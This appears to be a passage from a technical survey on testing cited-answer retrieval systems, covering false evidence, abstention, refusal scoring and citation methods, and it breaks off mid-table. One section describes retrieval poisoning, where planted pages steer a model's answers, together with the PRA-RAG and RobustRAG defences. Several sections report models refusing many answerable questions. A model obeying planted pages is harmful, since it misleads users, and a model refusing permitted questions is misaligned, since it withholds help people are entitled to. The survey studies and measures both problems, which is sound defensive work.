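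Instructions have a large effect. Without documents, GPT-4o-mini answered 96% of the questions correctly in a test by Amamou and colleagues. They also gave it false documents, which their system had first converted into a network of linked facts. The model then answered 0% correctly when instructed to rely on the documents alone, and 35% when also allowed to use its own knowledge. The paper also reports that the model detected every error and corrected 86% of them in the second case. This is hard to reconcile with 35% accuracy, so the direction of the difference is more trustworthy than its size.

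Researchers disagree about what a model should do with a passage that looks false. Wu and colleagues want it to weigh the passage against its own knowledge and give whichever answer is more likely to be right. Schimanski and colleagues define the task so that the content of every sentence must come from the cited source. Under that definition, a model that repeats a false passage has done the task correctly, and the maintainer of the collection is responsible for the error. RGB prompts the model to report that the documents contain factual errors and then give the correct answer.

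A system meant to give cited answers should report conflicts. If two passages disagree, the answer should give both claims, each with its citation. If a passage conflicts with the model's memory, the answer can cite the passage's claim and then add a warning, as in "The maximum dose is 300 mg (A). This is unusually high and may be an error." The reader can check the first sentence and can see that the second has no source. A scoring rule that requires a citation on every sentence would need an exception for such warnings.

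The main objection is that the model's memory may be out of date. After a guideline changes, a model trained on the old one could attach a warning to every correct answer, and readers would soon ignore its warnings. A test should therefore also count how often the system raises a warning on undamaged passages, including recently revised ones.

### Comparing the same questions before and after

Suppose that a system answers 200 questions, first from clean evidence and then from damaged evidence. It gets 160 right in the first run and 140 in the second, so its accuracy falls from 80% to 70%. Matching the two answers to each question reveals more:

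| | Right on damaged evidence | Wrong on damaged evidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on clean evidence | 130 | 30 | 160 |
| Wrong on clean evidence | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The damage broke 30 of the 160 correct answers, or 19%, and repaired 10 wrong ones. That 19% is nearly twice the ten-point fall in accuracy. If the damage had broken 20 answers and repaired none, accuracy would have fallen by the same amount, but the system would have been more robust. Repairs shouldn't cancel out breaks, because a lucky correct answer for one patient doesn't help another who receives the wrong dose.

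An answer can improve because the damage removed a misleading passage, because the model answered correctly from memory, or by chance. Many systems generate text partly at random, so the tester should also run the system twice on the clean evidence. If ten answers get worse and ten improve between those two runs, chance could account for all the improvements and about a third of the declines seen with the damaged evidence.

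Pairing makes the result more precise as well. With b broken answers, c repaired ones and n questions, the fall in accuracy and its 95% margin of error are:

Fall = (b − c) / n = (30 − 10) / 200 = 10 points

Margin = 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = 6.0 points

If the tester treated the runs as two unrelated sets of questions, the margin would be 8.4 points. Some questions are hard in both runs and others are easy in both, and pairing removes this shared variation. The 40 changed answers are also enough for a simple significance test. If the damage were as likely to repair an answer as to break one, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur in about 0.2% of tests.

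Yang and colleagues also report a paired measure, the share of questions answered correctly on clean documents that the model gets wrong on damaged ones. It adds little to their plain accuracies, because the models made so few mistakes on clean documents that almost no wrong answers could become right on damaged ones. In a system that gets a fifth of its real questions wrong, many more answers could change from wrong to right, which would hide new errors in the overall accuracy.

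The tester should then read the 30 broken answers and sort them by what went wrong, because a system that copied a false dose needs a different fix from one that cited the wrong passage or declined to answer.

### Planted documents

An attacker who can add pages to a collection, for example by editing a public encyclopedia, may write them so that the retriever selects them and the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Tests that corrupt sources at random underestimate this risk, because attackers try to make their pages convincing.

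One defence is to answer from separate groups of passages and combine the results. If a system answers from each of five passages separately and takes a vote, one planted passage can change only one vote. RobustRAG, a method from 2024, uses this kind of voting. Voting requires several model runs per question and is likely to fail when the evidence is spread over several passages or only one passage contains the answer.

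Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, avoid the repeated runs by combining the evidence before the model answers:

1. Retrieve K passages, somewhat more than the model needs, and form every possible subset of n passages.
2. Convert each subset into an embedding.
3. For each subset, measure the distance within which more than half of all the subsets lie. Select the subset with the shortest distance, since it is closest to the majority.
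4. Average the embeddings of the passages in that subset, giving more weight to those most similar to the question, and have the model answer once from the result.

In one test, planted pages made up 20% of the passages that Mistral-7B received for questions from Natural Questions. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 46% of the time and accuracy was 26%. With PRA-RAG, the attack succeeded 1% of the time and accuracy was 62%, about the same as for the undefended system on clean passages. RobustRAG was slightly more accurate, at 66%, but the attack succeeded 9% of the time. In a separate timing test, RobustRAG took about 27 seconds per question instead of six.

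PRA-RAG comes with a mathematical guarantee, which holds only if subsets without any planted page are in the majority. With ε planted pages, the condition is:

C(K − ε, n) > ½ × C(K, n)

C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n passages from K. In the main experiments, K is 8 and n is 3, which gives 56 subsets. One planted page leaves 35 of them clean, but two leave only 20, so the guarantee fails with two planted pages. If the system retrieves 12 passages instead, the guarantee holds for up to two.

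The answer can also be wrong even when the guarantee holds, because the guarantee only limits how far the attack can move the embedding of the selected evidence. That limit is loose. For Mistral-7B in the test above, it averaged 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees, where 90 degrees means no similarity. A planted page that changes a single number may hardly move the embedding, so the method could select it without exceeding the limit.

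Relying on the majority can be a mistake even without an attacker. If one retrieved page reports that a journal has retracted a study and seven older pages repeat the study's findings, the method may well discard the retraction. The last step also averages several passages into one embedding, which leaves no separate passages to cite. Tan and colleagues also tested a version that gives the model the selected passages as text, which would allow citations. In the same Mistral-7B test, that version had an accuracy of 47%, and the attack succeeded against it 9% of the time.

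## Deciding when the evidence is not enough

A damaged passage still contains some answer, but often the retrieved passages contain none, and the system should then abstain. Abstaining is difficult for models because the passages are usually on the right subject.

### Relevant evidence and sufficient evidence

Suppose a user asks "How much of the rise in sea level comes from expansion?" and the system retrieves the five constructed passages again. Passage A, "Seawater expands as it warms, so a warmer ocean takes up more room", is relevant, but none of the five passages gives an amount, so the evidence is not sufficient. Passages A and B are sufficient for the original question of why the sea level rises, so sufficiency depends on the question as well as the passages.

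Schimanski and colleagues' rules allow abstention only when no source is relevant, so they don't make this distinction. If passage A counts as relevant here, a correct abstention gets 0 for source quality, while an invented percentage that cites A gets 1. Checking attributability would expose the invention, but a builder should still score abstentions by whether the evidence was sufficient.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the context, meaning the supplied passages, as sufficient for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in it. Unlike the AIS test, this test doesn't need a particular answer to check, so a system can apply it before writing anything. The passages don't have to be true. A page that wrongly states that seawater contracts as it warms is sufficient for the question "What does warming do to seawater?"

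A passage is insufficient evidence if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. For the question "What country does Ali live in?", the sentence "Ali lives in Paris" isn't enough, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It would be enough if the passage added that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

Joren and colleagues labelled 115 questions and their contexts by hand, then tested whether a model could reproduce the labels. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to list the smaller questions an answer would depend on, answer each one, and then give a verdict. With one worked example in the prompt, it matched 93% of the labels. Searching the context for the known answer matched 81%, but a live system doesn't have that answer. The 93% has a margin of error of about five points, and a builder should repeat the check on questions from the field.

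They also tested how models answered these questions. The table gives percentages for the 63 questions with sufficient context and the 52 without.

| Model | Sufficient: right | Abstained | Wrong | Insufficient: right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
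| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most reliable of the four models when the context was sufficient, but it gave a wrong answer to more than a third of the questions where the context was insufficient. A builder who tested it only on answerable questions would have missed this. These are 2024 models and the samples are small, so the models' ranking matters less than the difference between results with and without sufficient context.

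On larger question sets, models were often right without sufficient context. On MuSiQue, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 49.5% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient and 83.4% when it was sufficient. Sometimes it had learned the answer in training, and sometimes it had a good chance of guessing correctly, as with yes-or-no questions. Joren and colleagues count these answers as successes, but they can't count as successes for a system that has to cite its sources, because no passage supports them.

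### Building questions that the sources can't answer

The simplest way to create a question that the evidence can't answer is to take an answerable one and replace every passage that contains the answer with a distractor. Without the distractors, the prompt would be shorter, and the model could use its length as a cue. The builder should also check that no passage in the new prompt contains the answer. Because the rest of the prompt stays the same, comparing the model's responses to the two versions shows whether it responds to the missing evidence.

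*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) reports a similar test that removed the data models needed for scientific tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 still earned credit for the expected answer in 85% of runs without the data. When the questions included the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer", the model chose it in 59% of runs without the data but still earned credit for the expected answer in 37%. It never chose that option when the data were intact. A prompt should therefore offer abstention explicitly.

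A builder can test for more specific defects by altering the question or a passage. For *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite answerable questions and their passages according to 176 instructions. These cover missing information, contradictions, ambiguity, false premises, requests for opinions, and passages with the wrong level of detail, such as two people's salaries for a question about a city's average income. Each defect comes in three strengths. The tested model should still answer at the mildest, so the benchmark also catches models that refuse whenever a passage looks slightly odd.

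To score on a defective question, a model had to refuse and give the code for the right reason. Claude Sonnet 4 did best on questions with a single source document, at 73.0%, but scored only 36.1% on those with several, where DeepSeek-R1 led with 47.4%. These scores understate how often models refused, because a refusal for the wrong reason counted as a failure. GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made on the single-document set, but it also refused more than 60% of the answerable questions. Models that missed fewer refusals generally refused more answerable questions (a correlation of −0.78). A human expert also rejected as faulty about 7% of the items sampled from the single-document set and 12% of those from the multi-document set.

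The most realistic test uses questions for which the system's own retriever failed, because they show how the model handles the near misses it will receive in use. Someone has to read the passages, though, to confirm that the answer is missing. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research assistant that groups can run on their own computers, reports that two Qwen models scored lower with five retrieved abstracts than with none. When the right document was missing, they declined to answer instead of using what they knew. This lowered their scores, although a system restricted to its sources should decline in such cases. A third model, gpt-oss-20b, ended 162 of 199 responses without a final answer. Testers should count such blanks separately from refusals, because blanks give the user no information about the evidence.

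Another method uses a collection with dated pages. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) took the wiki of the video game Minecraft as it stood on 31 March 2025 and generated 700 questions answerable from it and 300 about things documented only later. One of the 300 asks how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The correct answer is 4, but the retrieved pages cover only leather, iron, gold and diamond. Gemma 4 31B replied that the context listed only those variants and didn't contain the answer. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour "is not a recognized item in the game" and would provide 0 points.

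*DeclineCraft* classes Qwen's reply as a premise denial, not an abstention. The distinction matters in any field that changes. If a lawyer asks about a statute passed last week, the model should say that the collection doesn't mention it, because claiming that no such statute exists would badly mislead the lawyer.

Across 27 models, some tested both with and without extended reasoning, the average rate of correct abstention was 17.1% without retrieval and 56.4% with five retrieved passages. Larger and newer models were not reliably better. Joren and colleagues measured abstention on all questions, including answerable ones, so their finding that retrieval cut Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstentions from 100% to 18.6% does not show that retrieval makes correct abstention rarer. A large drop was desirable, because the figure apparently comes from a set on which the supplied pages were sufficient for 77.4%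 of questions, and a perfect system would have abstained on only the other 22.6%.

### Counting both errors

Suppose that a test has 100 answerable and 50 unanswerable questions, and that a system refuses 10 of the answerable ones and 30 of the unanswerable ones:

| | Refused | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Unanswerable | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 110 | 150 |

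Refusal precision is the share of refusals that were right, and refusal recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the system refused. The same two measures apply to answering:

Refusing: precision = 30/40 = 0.75, recall = 30/50 = 0.60, F1 = 0.67

Answering: precision = 90/110 = 0.82, recall = 90/100 = 0.90, F1 = 0.86

Mean of the two F1 scores = 0.76

This mean is the refusal part of Song and colleagues' TRUST score. It doesn't depend on whether the 90 answers are correct.

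The overall refusal rate is 40/150, or 27%, but this figure combines correct refusals with false ones. At the same rate, a system's mean F1 would be 0.29 if all 40 refused questions were answerable and 0.92 if all 40 were unanswerable.

Current models differ widely in how often they abstain. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions on Arctic science, each with an option to abstain. In a second version, they replaced the correct answer with another wrong one. ChatGPT Astra abstained on 74.1% of the questions without a correct option, but also on 63.0% of those with one. ChatGPT 5.6 Terra abstained on 1.5% and 0.0%, respectively. On average, removing the correct answer raised abstention by only five percentage points. The models received no source passages and no expert reviewed the questions, so the test is little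 guide to how these models would use evidence.

*LIT-RAGBench* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 correctly abstained on every task with contradictory sources. The model also refused 25.9% of the questions it had enough information to answer, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5.

Refusal precision also depends on the proportion of unanswerable questions in the test. If the system above received 1,000 answerable questions and 50 unanswerable ones, and refused the same share of each as before, it would make 100 false refusals and 30 correct ones. Its refusal precision would fall from 0.75 to 0.23, though the system is the same. A builder should therefore report the share of answerable questions refused (10%) and the share of unanswerable questions answered (40%), which don't depend on the mix.

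### When an answer is worth the risk

How cautious a system should be depends on the harm that a wrong answer does. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and abstaining earns 0. If p is the chance that the answer is right, then:

Expected score of answering = p − c(1 − p)

This is above 0, and answering is better than abstaining, when

p > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, the threshold for answering is 0.5. If it loses four times as many, the threshold is 0.8. An answer with a 70% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.7 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.5, so the system should abstain.

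When the model abstains, someone often has to look up the answer. If an abstention therefore loses *a* points, the threshold falls to (*c* − *a*) / (1 + *c*), which is 0.7 when *c* = 4 and *a* = 0.5.

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a different scale, on which success earns 1, an error earns 0 and falling back to a safe option earns c. The threshold is then c, so the paper's setting of 0.8 is equivalent to a penalty of 4 for an error on the scale used here. On competition mathematics, training with that setting reduced the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, and the success rate fell by only 3.1 points compared with training that rewarded success alone. The model had evidently been guessing at many problems it couldn't solve. It is unknown whether this training would work as well for questions answered from documents.

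The threshold is only useful if the model's confidence is calibrated, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Muhamed and colleagues found that models gave more than 73% of their responses with maximum confidence, while only 40 to 69% were correct. A threshold of 0.8 would let nearly all of those responses through. For a system that cites its sources, p should be the chance that the answer is both right and supported by those sources, because a model can be justifiably confident of something it remembers but the sources don't support.

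A builder can use the stated confidence only to rank answers, without treating it as a probability. The table below uses invented data to show what happens when a system ranks 100 answers by confidence and gives only the top 40, the top 70 or all of them. Coverage is the share of questions answered.

| Coverage | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Score with c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 38 | 2 | 95% | 30 |
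| 70% | 65 | 5 | 93% | 45 |
| 100% | 80 | 20 | 80% | 0 |

Accuracy usually falls as coverage rises. The better the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones, the further coverage can rise before accuracy drops much. At full coverage, the system is 80% accurate but scores zero for c = 4. The 80% threshold applies to each answer, not to the average, and the 30 least confident answers are right only half the time. Leaving them out raises the score to 45. Cutting coverage further, to 40%, improves accuracy but loses useful answers. The builder should choose the cut-off on one set of labelled questions and confirm it on another.

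Joren and colleagues improved such curves by combining the model's confidence with an automatic label for whether the context was sufficient. A simple statistical model used both to predict wrong answers, and the system abstained when the predicted risk was too high. On HotpotQA, this raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy by more than five points at about 70% coverage. For Gemma 2 27B on MuSiQue, adding the label brought no improvement. The researchers didn't make the system abstain whenever the context was insufficient, because it would then have withheld correct answers from memory. A builder who doesn't want such answers can use the label as a separate check and have the system abstain whenever the context is labelled insufficient.

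### Training a model to judge its evidence

Training a model to abstain can leave it abstaining too rarely or too often. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned a Mistral model on 2,000 MuSiQue questions, after changing the answer to "I don't know" for 400 with insufficient context. The model then abstained on only 2.2% of test questions, compared with 11.8% before training. On DeclineCraft, Song and colleagues' training method, Trust-Align, raised a small Qwen model's correct abstentions from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the trained model attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions.

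Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, tried to train both abilities together with reinforcement learning. They used HotpotQA and QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, because both identify the passages that contain the answer. They built the training examples as follows:

1. Retrieve five passages for each question in several ways, including keyword search, embedding search and random selection, so that some distractors resemble evidence closely and others don't.
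2. Split the questions for each retriever at random into two halves.
3. In one half, make sure the answer is available. If the retriever missed a key passage, put it in place of the lowest-ranked one.
4. In the other half, replace every key passage with a distractor.
5. Merge the sets and delete duplicates.

The equal split prevents the model from earning a high reward by always answering or always abstaining. In a simpler version, answerable questions came with only the key passages and unanswerable ones came with random distractors, which made the two types easy to tell apart. Training on that version reduced accuracy on HotpotQA from 81.2% to 78.4%, and reduced the overlap between the model's quotations and the labelled evidence from 70 to 45.

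The model has to respond in one of two formats. It can quote the sentences that support its answer and then answer, or it can declare the evidence insufficient and offer an answer from memory. The reward checks the format first, then the choice between the two, and then the content, and it stops at the first failure:

| Response | Evidence sufficient | Evidence insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid format | 0 | 0 |
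| Quotes evidence and answers | 1.5 + content | 0.5 |
| Declares the evidence insufficient | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The content reward is a weighted sum of how closely the quoted sentences match the labelled evidence and how closely the answer matches the expected one. ROUGE-L scores both matches by the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order. An answer from memory earns nothing extra. The training algorithm compares the rewards of several responses to the same prompt.

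This reward implies a threshold for answering. If s is the probability that the evidence is sufficient and r is the expected content reward, answering has a higher expected reward than declaring the evidence insufficient when s > 1 / (2 + r). The threshold is never above one half, and with r = 1 it is one third. GRACE can therefore encourage a model to answer even when the evidence is probably insufficient. Someone building a medical model would need to change the reward values, for example by raising the reward for a correct abstention.

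Zhao and colleagues compared GRACE with plain prompting, a more elaborate prompting method, supervised fine-tuning on the same data, two earlier training methods and three search agents. The search agents had to respond after a single retrieval instead of searching repeatedly. The table shows the versions based on Qwen3-4B. "Answered" is the percentage of answerable questions for which a language model judged the answer correct, and "flagged" is the percentage of unanswerable questions for which the tested model signalled insufficient evidence. ARENA is a reinforcement learning method that doesn't reward abstention.

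| Method | QASPER: answered | QASPER: flagged | HotpotQA: answered | HotpotQA: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 78.8 | 42.2 | 89.5 | 60.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.3 | 67.3 | 84.1 | 44.1 |
| Trust-Align | 36.8 | 61.0 | 11.5 | 96.6 |
| ARENA | 73.5 | 20.7 | 90.5 | 38.7 |
| GRACE | 74.3 | 74.9 | 91.6 | 66.2 |

On QASPER, GRACE flagged far more unanswerable questions than prompting did and lost less than five points on the answerable ones. On HotpotQA, it flagged only 11 more questions out of 204, and Zhao and colleagues trained each model only once, so the improvement could be chance. Training had the opposite effect on Llama 3.1 8B, which answered 88.9% of answerable HotpotQA questions correctly, up from 27.4%, but flagged only 44.6% of unanswerable ones, down from 89.2%. GRACE evidently corrected both an overconfident model and an overcautious one, but it didn't bring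 them to the same balance between answering and flagging. It also needs training questions with the key sentences already marked, which few specialised fields have.

### Partial answers

A model can also answer from memory with a warning, as in GRACE, instead of simply refusing. This may help a casual user, but in a system that promises cited answers, it brings back the unsupported claims that abstention was meant to prevent.

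A partial answer keeps to what the sources support and states what is missing. For the question about expansion, it could be: "Seawater expands as it warms (A). The sources do not state how much of the rise this causes." The user gets a fact they can check and knows what to look for next. If the problem is instead an ambiguous question, the system can answer each reading separately or ask which one the user meant.

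When the evidence answers only part of a question, a model may fill the reply with loosely related facts and mention the gap at the end, where a hurried reader will miss it. If the missing information is what the user asked for, the reply should begin by stating the gap. Partial answers don't fit the refusal scores, which count each reply as either an answer or a refusal. A tester can instead divide the question into parts, label each part as answerable or not, and count false and missed refusals by part.

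Searching again is another option, but it can weaken abstention. When *DeclineCraft* allowed models up to two more rounds of retrieval, correct abstentions fell from 56.4% to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, then searched further, found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that. The extra rounds also lengthened the prompt, so the experiment can't show whether the new searches or the added length caused the drop in correct abstentions. A builder who adds a second search should test it on unanswerable questions as well as answerable ones.

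## Choosing how the system retrieves, cites and verifies

A system may abstain too often because its retriever misses passages that are in the collection, and changing the answering model will not fix that. A builder can change how the system retrieves passages, produces citations and checks finished answers without changing the answering model, though some of these measures involve training a smaller component to work alongside it.

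### How retrieval limits the answer

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch-Slice*, write the accuracy of a system as a product. R means that the retriever supplied enough evidence to answer the question, and U means that the model used it correctly:

P(correct) = P(R) × P(U | R)

If the retriever finds the needed passage for 80% of questions and the model uses it correctly in 90% of those, the system can answer at most 72% of questions correctly from cited evidence (0.8 × 0.9). A perfect model would raise that limit to 80%, and a perfect retriever would raise it to 90%. These figures exclude correct answers from memory, which have no source to cite.

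Retrieving more passages makes the evidence more likely to reach the prompt, but the extra distractors often make the model less likely to use it correctly. If retrieval rises to 90% and correct use falls to 78%, the ceiling drops to 70.2%. The extra passages raise the ceiling only if correct use stays above 80%. Chen, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *ReFilter*, observed this pattern with several models. As they retrieved more passages, the share of questions with the evidence in the prompt kept rising, but accuracy peaked and then fell.

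Retrieval limits accuracy more when a question needs several passages. If a retriever finds each of two passages 80% of the time, independently, it finds both only 64% of the time.

A builder can estimate the two factors by reading the retrieved passages for about 100 questions and marking whether each question's passages are sufficient to answer it. The share of questions with sufficient passages estimates the first factor, and the system's accuracy on that subset estimates the second.

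In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured both factors on a related task, recovering a missing reference. They removed a citation from a passage in a computer science paper, then gave a model five actions to search Semantic Scholar, an index of research papers, and select the paper the passage had cited. The table gives percentages for 299 passages.

| System | Found the paper | Chose it once found | Overall |
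|---|---|---|---|
| First result of a fixed search | 35.5 | – | 35.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6 | 84.2 | 49.4 |
| AttriCite | 68.1 | 87.7 | 59.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.9 | 89.8 | 63.7 |

AttriCite is Qwen3-4B trained with reinforcement learning on 350 examples and rewarded only for selecting the right paper. Most of its gain came from better searching. It also gained 11 points on biomedical papers, although its training included none. But Gemma 4 31B, a larger model without this training, reached 72.0%, so a builder who can afford to run it may not need to train a model.

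All three models missed more references because their searches didn't find them than because they found them but didn't choose them, even though Choi and colleagues had kept only references that a simple search could find. The test is a limited measure of citation quality, because another paper may support the passage just as well as the one its author cited, and the cited paper may not support it at all.

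### Shortening what the model reads

A builder can also retrieve many passages and then remove most of the text before the model sees it. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mody, September 2026) compared several ways of doing this. Qwen2.5-7B answered every question, and an entailment model scored the citations. The questions came from QASPER and ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions with five Wikipedia passages each.

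Reranking uses a second model to rate the retrieved text against the question and keeps the best-rated pieces. Extraction keeps the individual sentences most similar to the question. RECOMP writes a summary, and LLMLingua-2 deletes the less important words. Mody scored the citations twice, once against the shortened text that the model had read and once against the original sentences. These are the results on 944 ASQA questions when each method had to cut the text to a quarter or less:

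| Method | Text kept | Citation precision, shortened text | Citation precision, original text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shortening | 100% | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Reranking | 20% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Extraction | 26% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| RECOMP | 8% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| LLMLingua-2 | 26% | 0.53 | 0.10 |

The cuts affected citations and answers differently. Reranking raised citation precision from 0.51 to 0.69, but the share of expected short answers that appeared in the response fell from 0.34 to 0.25. With extraction, precision stayed between 0.42 and 0.49 as the text shrank from half to about a twentieth of its original length, while the answer score fell steadily from 0.32 to 0.15. This is probably because a model with less evidence can still cite what remains, and precision doesn't measure what is missing. Reranking doesn't always improve precision, which fell from 0.48 to 0.39 on QASPER.

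The RECOMP result shows a different problem. The model cites the summary accurately, but the summary doesn't record which source sentences it came from. Mody tried to recover them by checking whether any of the ten most similarly worded source sentences entailed the summary text on its own. This succeeded for only 41% of the summary text. A summary sentence that correctly combines two source sentences would fail this test, so the score of 0.12 may well understate the support. A second checker found nearly the same gap on 100 of the questions (0.78 and 0.13), but no person verified the scores. Extraction is safer than summarising for a system that has to cite its sources, because each extracted sentence can keep its original identifier.

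*DeepResearch-Slice* extracts spans, continuous pieces of text of any length. A small trained component predicts where each useful span starts and ends, and ordinary code copies it word for word from the documents. The answering model then reads only the spans. With an unchanged Qwen2.5-7B, this raised average accuracy on six question sets from 19.1% to 33.0%. The component's training data came from two of the six sets, but the average on the other four still rose from 20.7% to 33.6%.

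The comparison may overstate the method's benefit, because the unfiltered model scored only 3.1% on MuSiQue, while an untuned model about half its size scored 5.7% after one search in Ren and colleagues' tests. Lu and colleagues also report no citation scores, although each span's known position would make it easy to cite. Span selection could also cut off a qualification, which the answering model can't recover.

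*ReFilter* works on single tokens and keeps the passages out of the prompt altogether:

1. An encoder converts every token of the retrieved passages into a list of numbers.
2. A gate compares each token with the model's current state and gives it a weight between 0 and 1. A second, learned weight reflects the token's position.
3. The filter adds up the weighted tokens and adds the result to the activations in the model's last layers.

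The answering model stays unchanged, but the encoder and gate need training. On five sets of biomedical questions, Chen and colleagues report that the filter had the best average with every model they tried, including 70.0% accuracy for Qwen2.5-14B, but it led the next-best method by at most 1.8 points. On four general question sets, the same model averaged an F1 of 35.6 with the filter and 33.3 without retrieval, a small gain for the added complexity. The larger problem is that the filter, like PRA-RAG's averaging, leaves no separate passages to cite.

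### Four ways to produce citations

Systems differ in when they choose the evidence for a sentence, which determines what a citation can guarantee.

| Method | Steps | Cost | What the citation can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, then search | Write from memory, search with the question and answer, attach a passage | One model run, plus a search per answer or per sentence | Support, if a checker confirms it, but no influence on the original sentence |
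| Answer from passages, cite afterwards | Retrieve, write without citations, match each sentence to a passage | A second pass over the answer | Support, if a checker confirms it; the model had the passage but may not have used it |
| Cite while writing | Retrieve, write the sentences and citations together | One model run | Nothing by itself; code can ensure that the source exists |
| Select evidence first | Retrieve, choose spans, group them, write a sentence from each group | Several model runs | Which text the model had to express, but not that it added nothing |

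*Attributed Question Answering* (2022) describes a method in which the model answers from memory and the system then searches for a page that supports the answer. This works with any model, but it amounts to deliberate post-rationalisation, and often no supporting page exists. In Gao and colleagues' tests, it produced much lower citation recall than answering from retrieved passages.

Adding citations after the answer is written gives the builder more freedom, because a separate component can match the answer to its sources. The simplest component looks for source text similar to the answer. *GenerationPrograms* (2025) instead has a model write a small program that would rebuild the finished answer from source sentences, and cites the sentences that the program uses. Its citation F1 for individual sentences was 47.4, compared with 7.8 for simply prompting a model to find the sources. The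 program shows one way to get from the sources to the answer, but the model may have reached the answer another way.

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared adding citations while writing an answer with adding them to a finished draft. The tests covered four datasets and mostly used Llama-3.1-8B. On ALCE, the most elaborate method for citing afterwards supplied 75% of the expected citations, compared with 37% for its counterpart that cited while writing. On scientific papers, the two were about equal. People found every claim supported in 78% of the answers with citations added afterwards and 69% of those with citations added during writing.

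Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after writing the answer for high-stakes uses. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because the methods they compared differed in more than timing and one result is hard to interpret. On FEVER, citing while writing scored 94% for correctness (measured as F1) but supplied only 27% of the expected citations. If recall were also 27%, F1 could not exceed 43%. The evidence is clearer that retrieval mattered more than timing. On FEVER, adding retrieval to a plain prompt raised F1 from 27% to 77% for citing while writing.

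A builder who prefers a single run can ask for a quotation with every citation, so that code can check it. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions. The first relies on the prompt alone. The second restricts the model's output so that every quotation copies the document exactly. The third lets the model write freely, then replaces any inexact quotation with the most similar text in the cited document. The table gives F1 scores for Qwen3-8B, first for citing the right document and then for quoting the right words. BioASQ is a set of biomedical questions.

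| Version | ASQA | BioASQ | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 33.9 / 12.8 | 58.1 / 6.2 | 56.4 / 5.6 |
| Restricted output | 74.6 / 55.1 | 43.4 / 17.4 | 65.8 / 27.2 |
| Repaired quotations | 81.0 / 61.9 | 49.3 / 24.2 | 53.9 / 28.4 |

Qwen found the right document much more often than the right words to quote. Repairing its quotations made them more accurate on all three datasets, but for a second model, Gemma-3-12B, repair lowered the quotation score on BioASQ from 28.8 to 20.9. Repairing a quotation shouldn't change which document the model cites, so part of the large gain on ASQA must have another cause. On BioASQ, 81.8% of citations went to the first two of five documents. Rotating the order of the documents would show whether their position caused this.

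Selecting the evidence first makes checking easier for the reader. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, had Gemini select relevant spans, group those that belonged in one sentence, and write the sentences in order. The version that people rated combined the last two steps in one run. They compared it with ALCE's method of citing whole documents while writing:

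| Task and method | Sentences fully supported | Time to check an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, citing while writing | 87.6% | 59 seconds |
| Questions, evidence first | 94.4% | 35 seconds |
| News summaries, citing while writing | 89.3% | 47 seconds |
| News summaries, evidence first | 79.9% | 22 seconds |

Checking was faster because the citations for each sentence covered far less text, an average of 48 tokens for questions instead of 2,153. However, it is harder to fully support a sentence with a shorter citation. In about 42% of the sentences that failed, the cited spans supported part of the content, and the missing details were often right next to them. The model could see the text around the spans, so it could use words that it didn't cite. Showing it only the spans would prevent this, though it could still add something from memory. Yan and colleagues extend the approach by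 having the model link parts of its planned answer to documents and check those links before it writes.

### Checking the finished answer

The first check is whether the reference exists. A system with a fixed collection can guarantee this by accepting only the identifiers of passages it retrieved. On the open web, models may invent addresses. To measure how often they do, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, April 2026) tested every link in the answers ten commercial systems gave to 100 research questions. It classed a dead link as stale if the Wayback Machine, a web archive, had a copy of the page, and as fabricated if not.

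| System | Links | Did not open | Classed as fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
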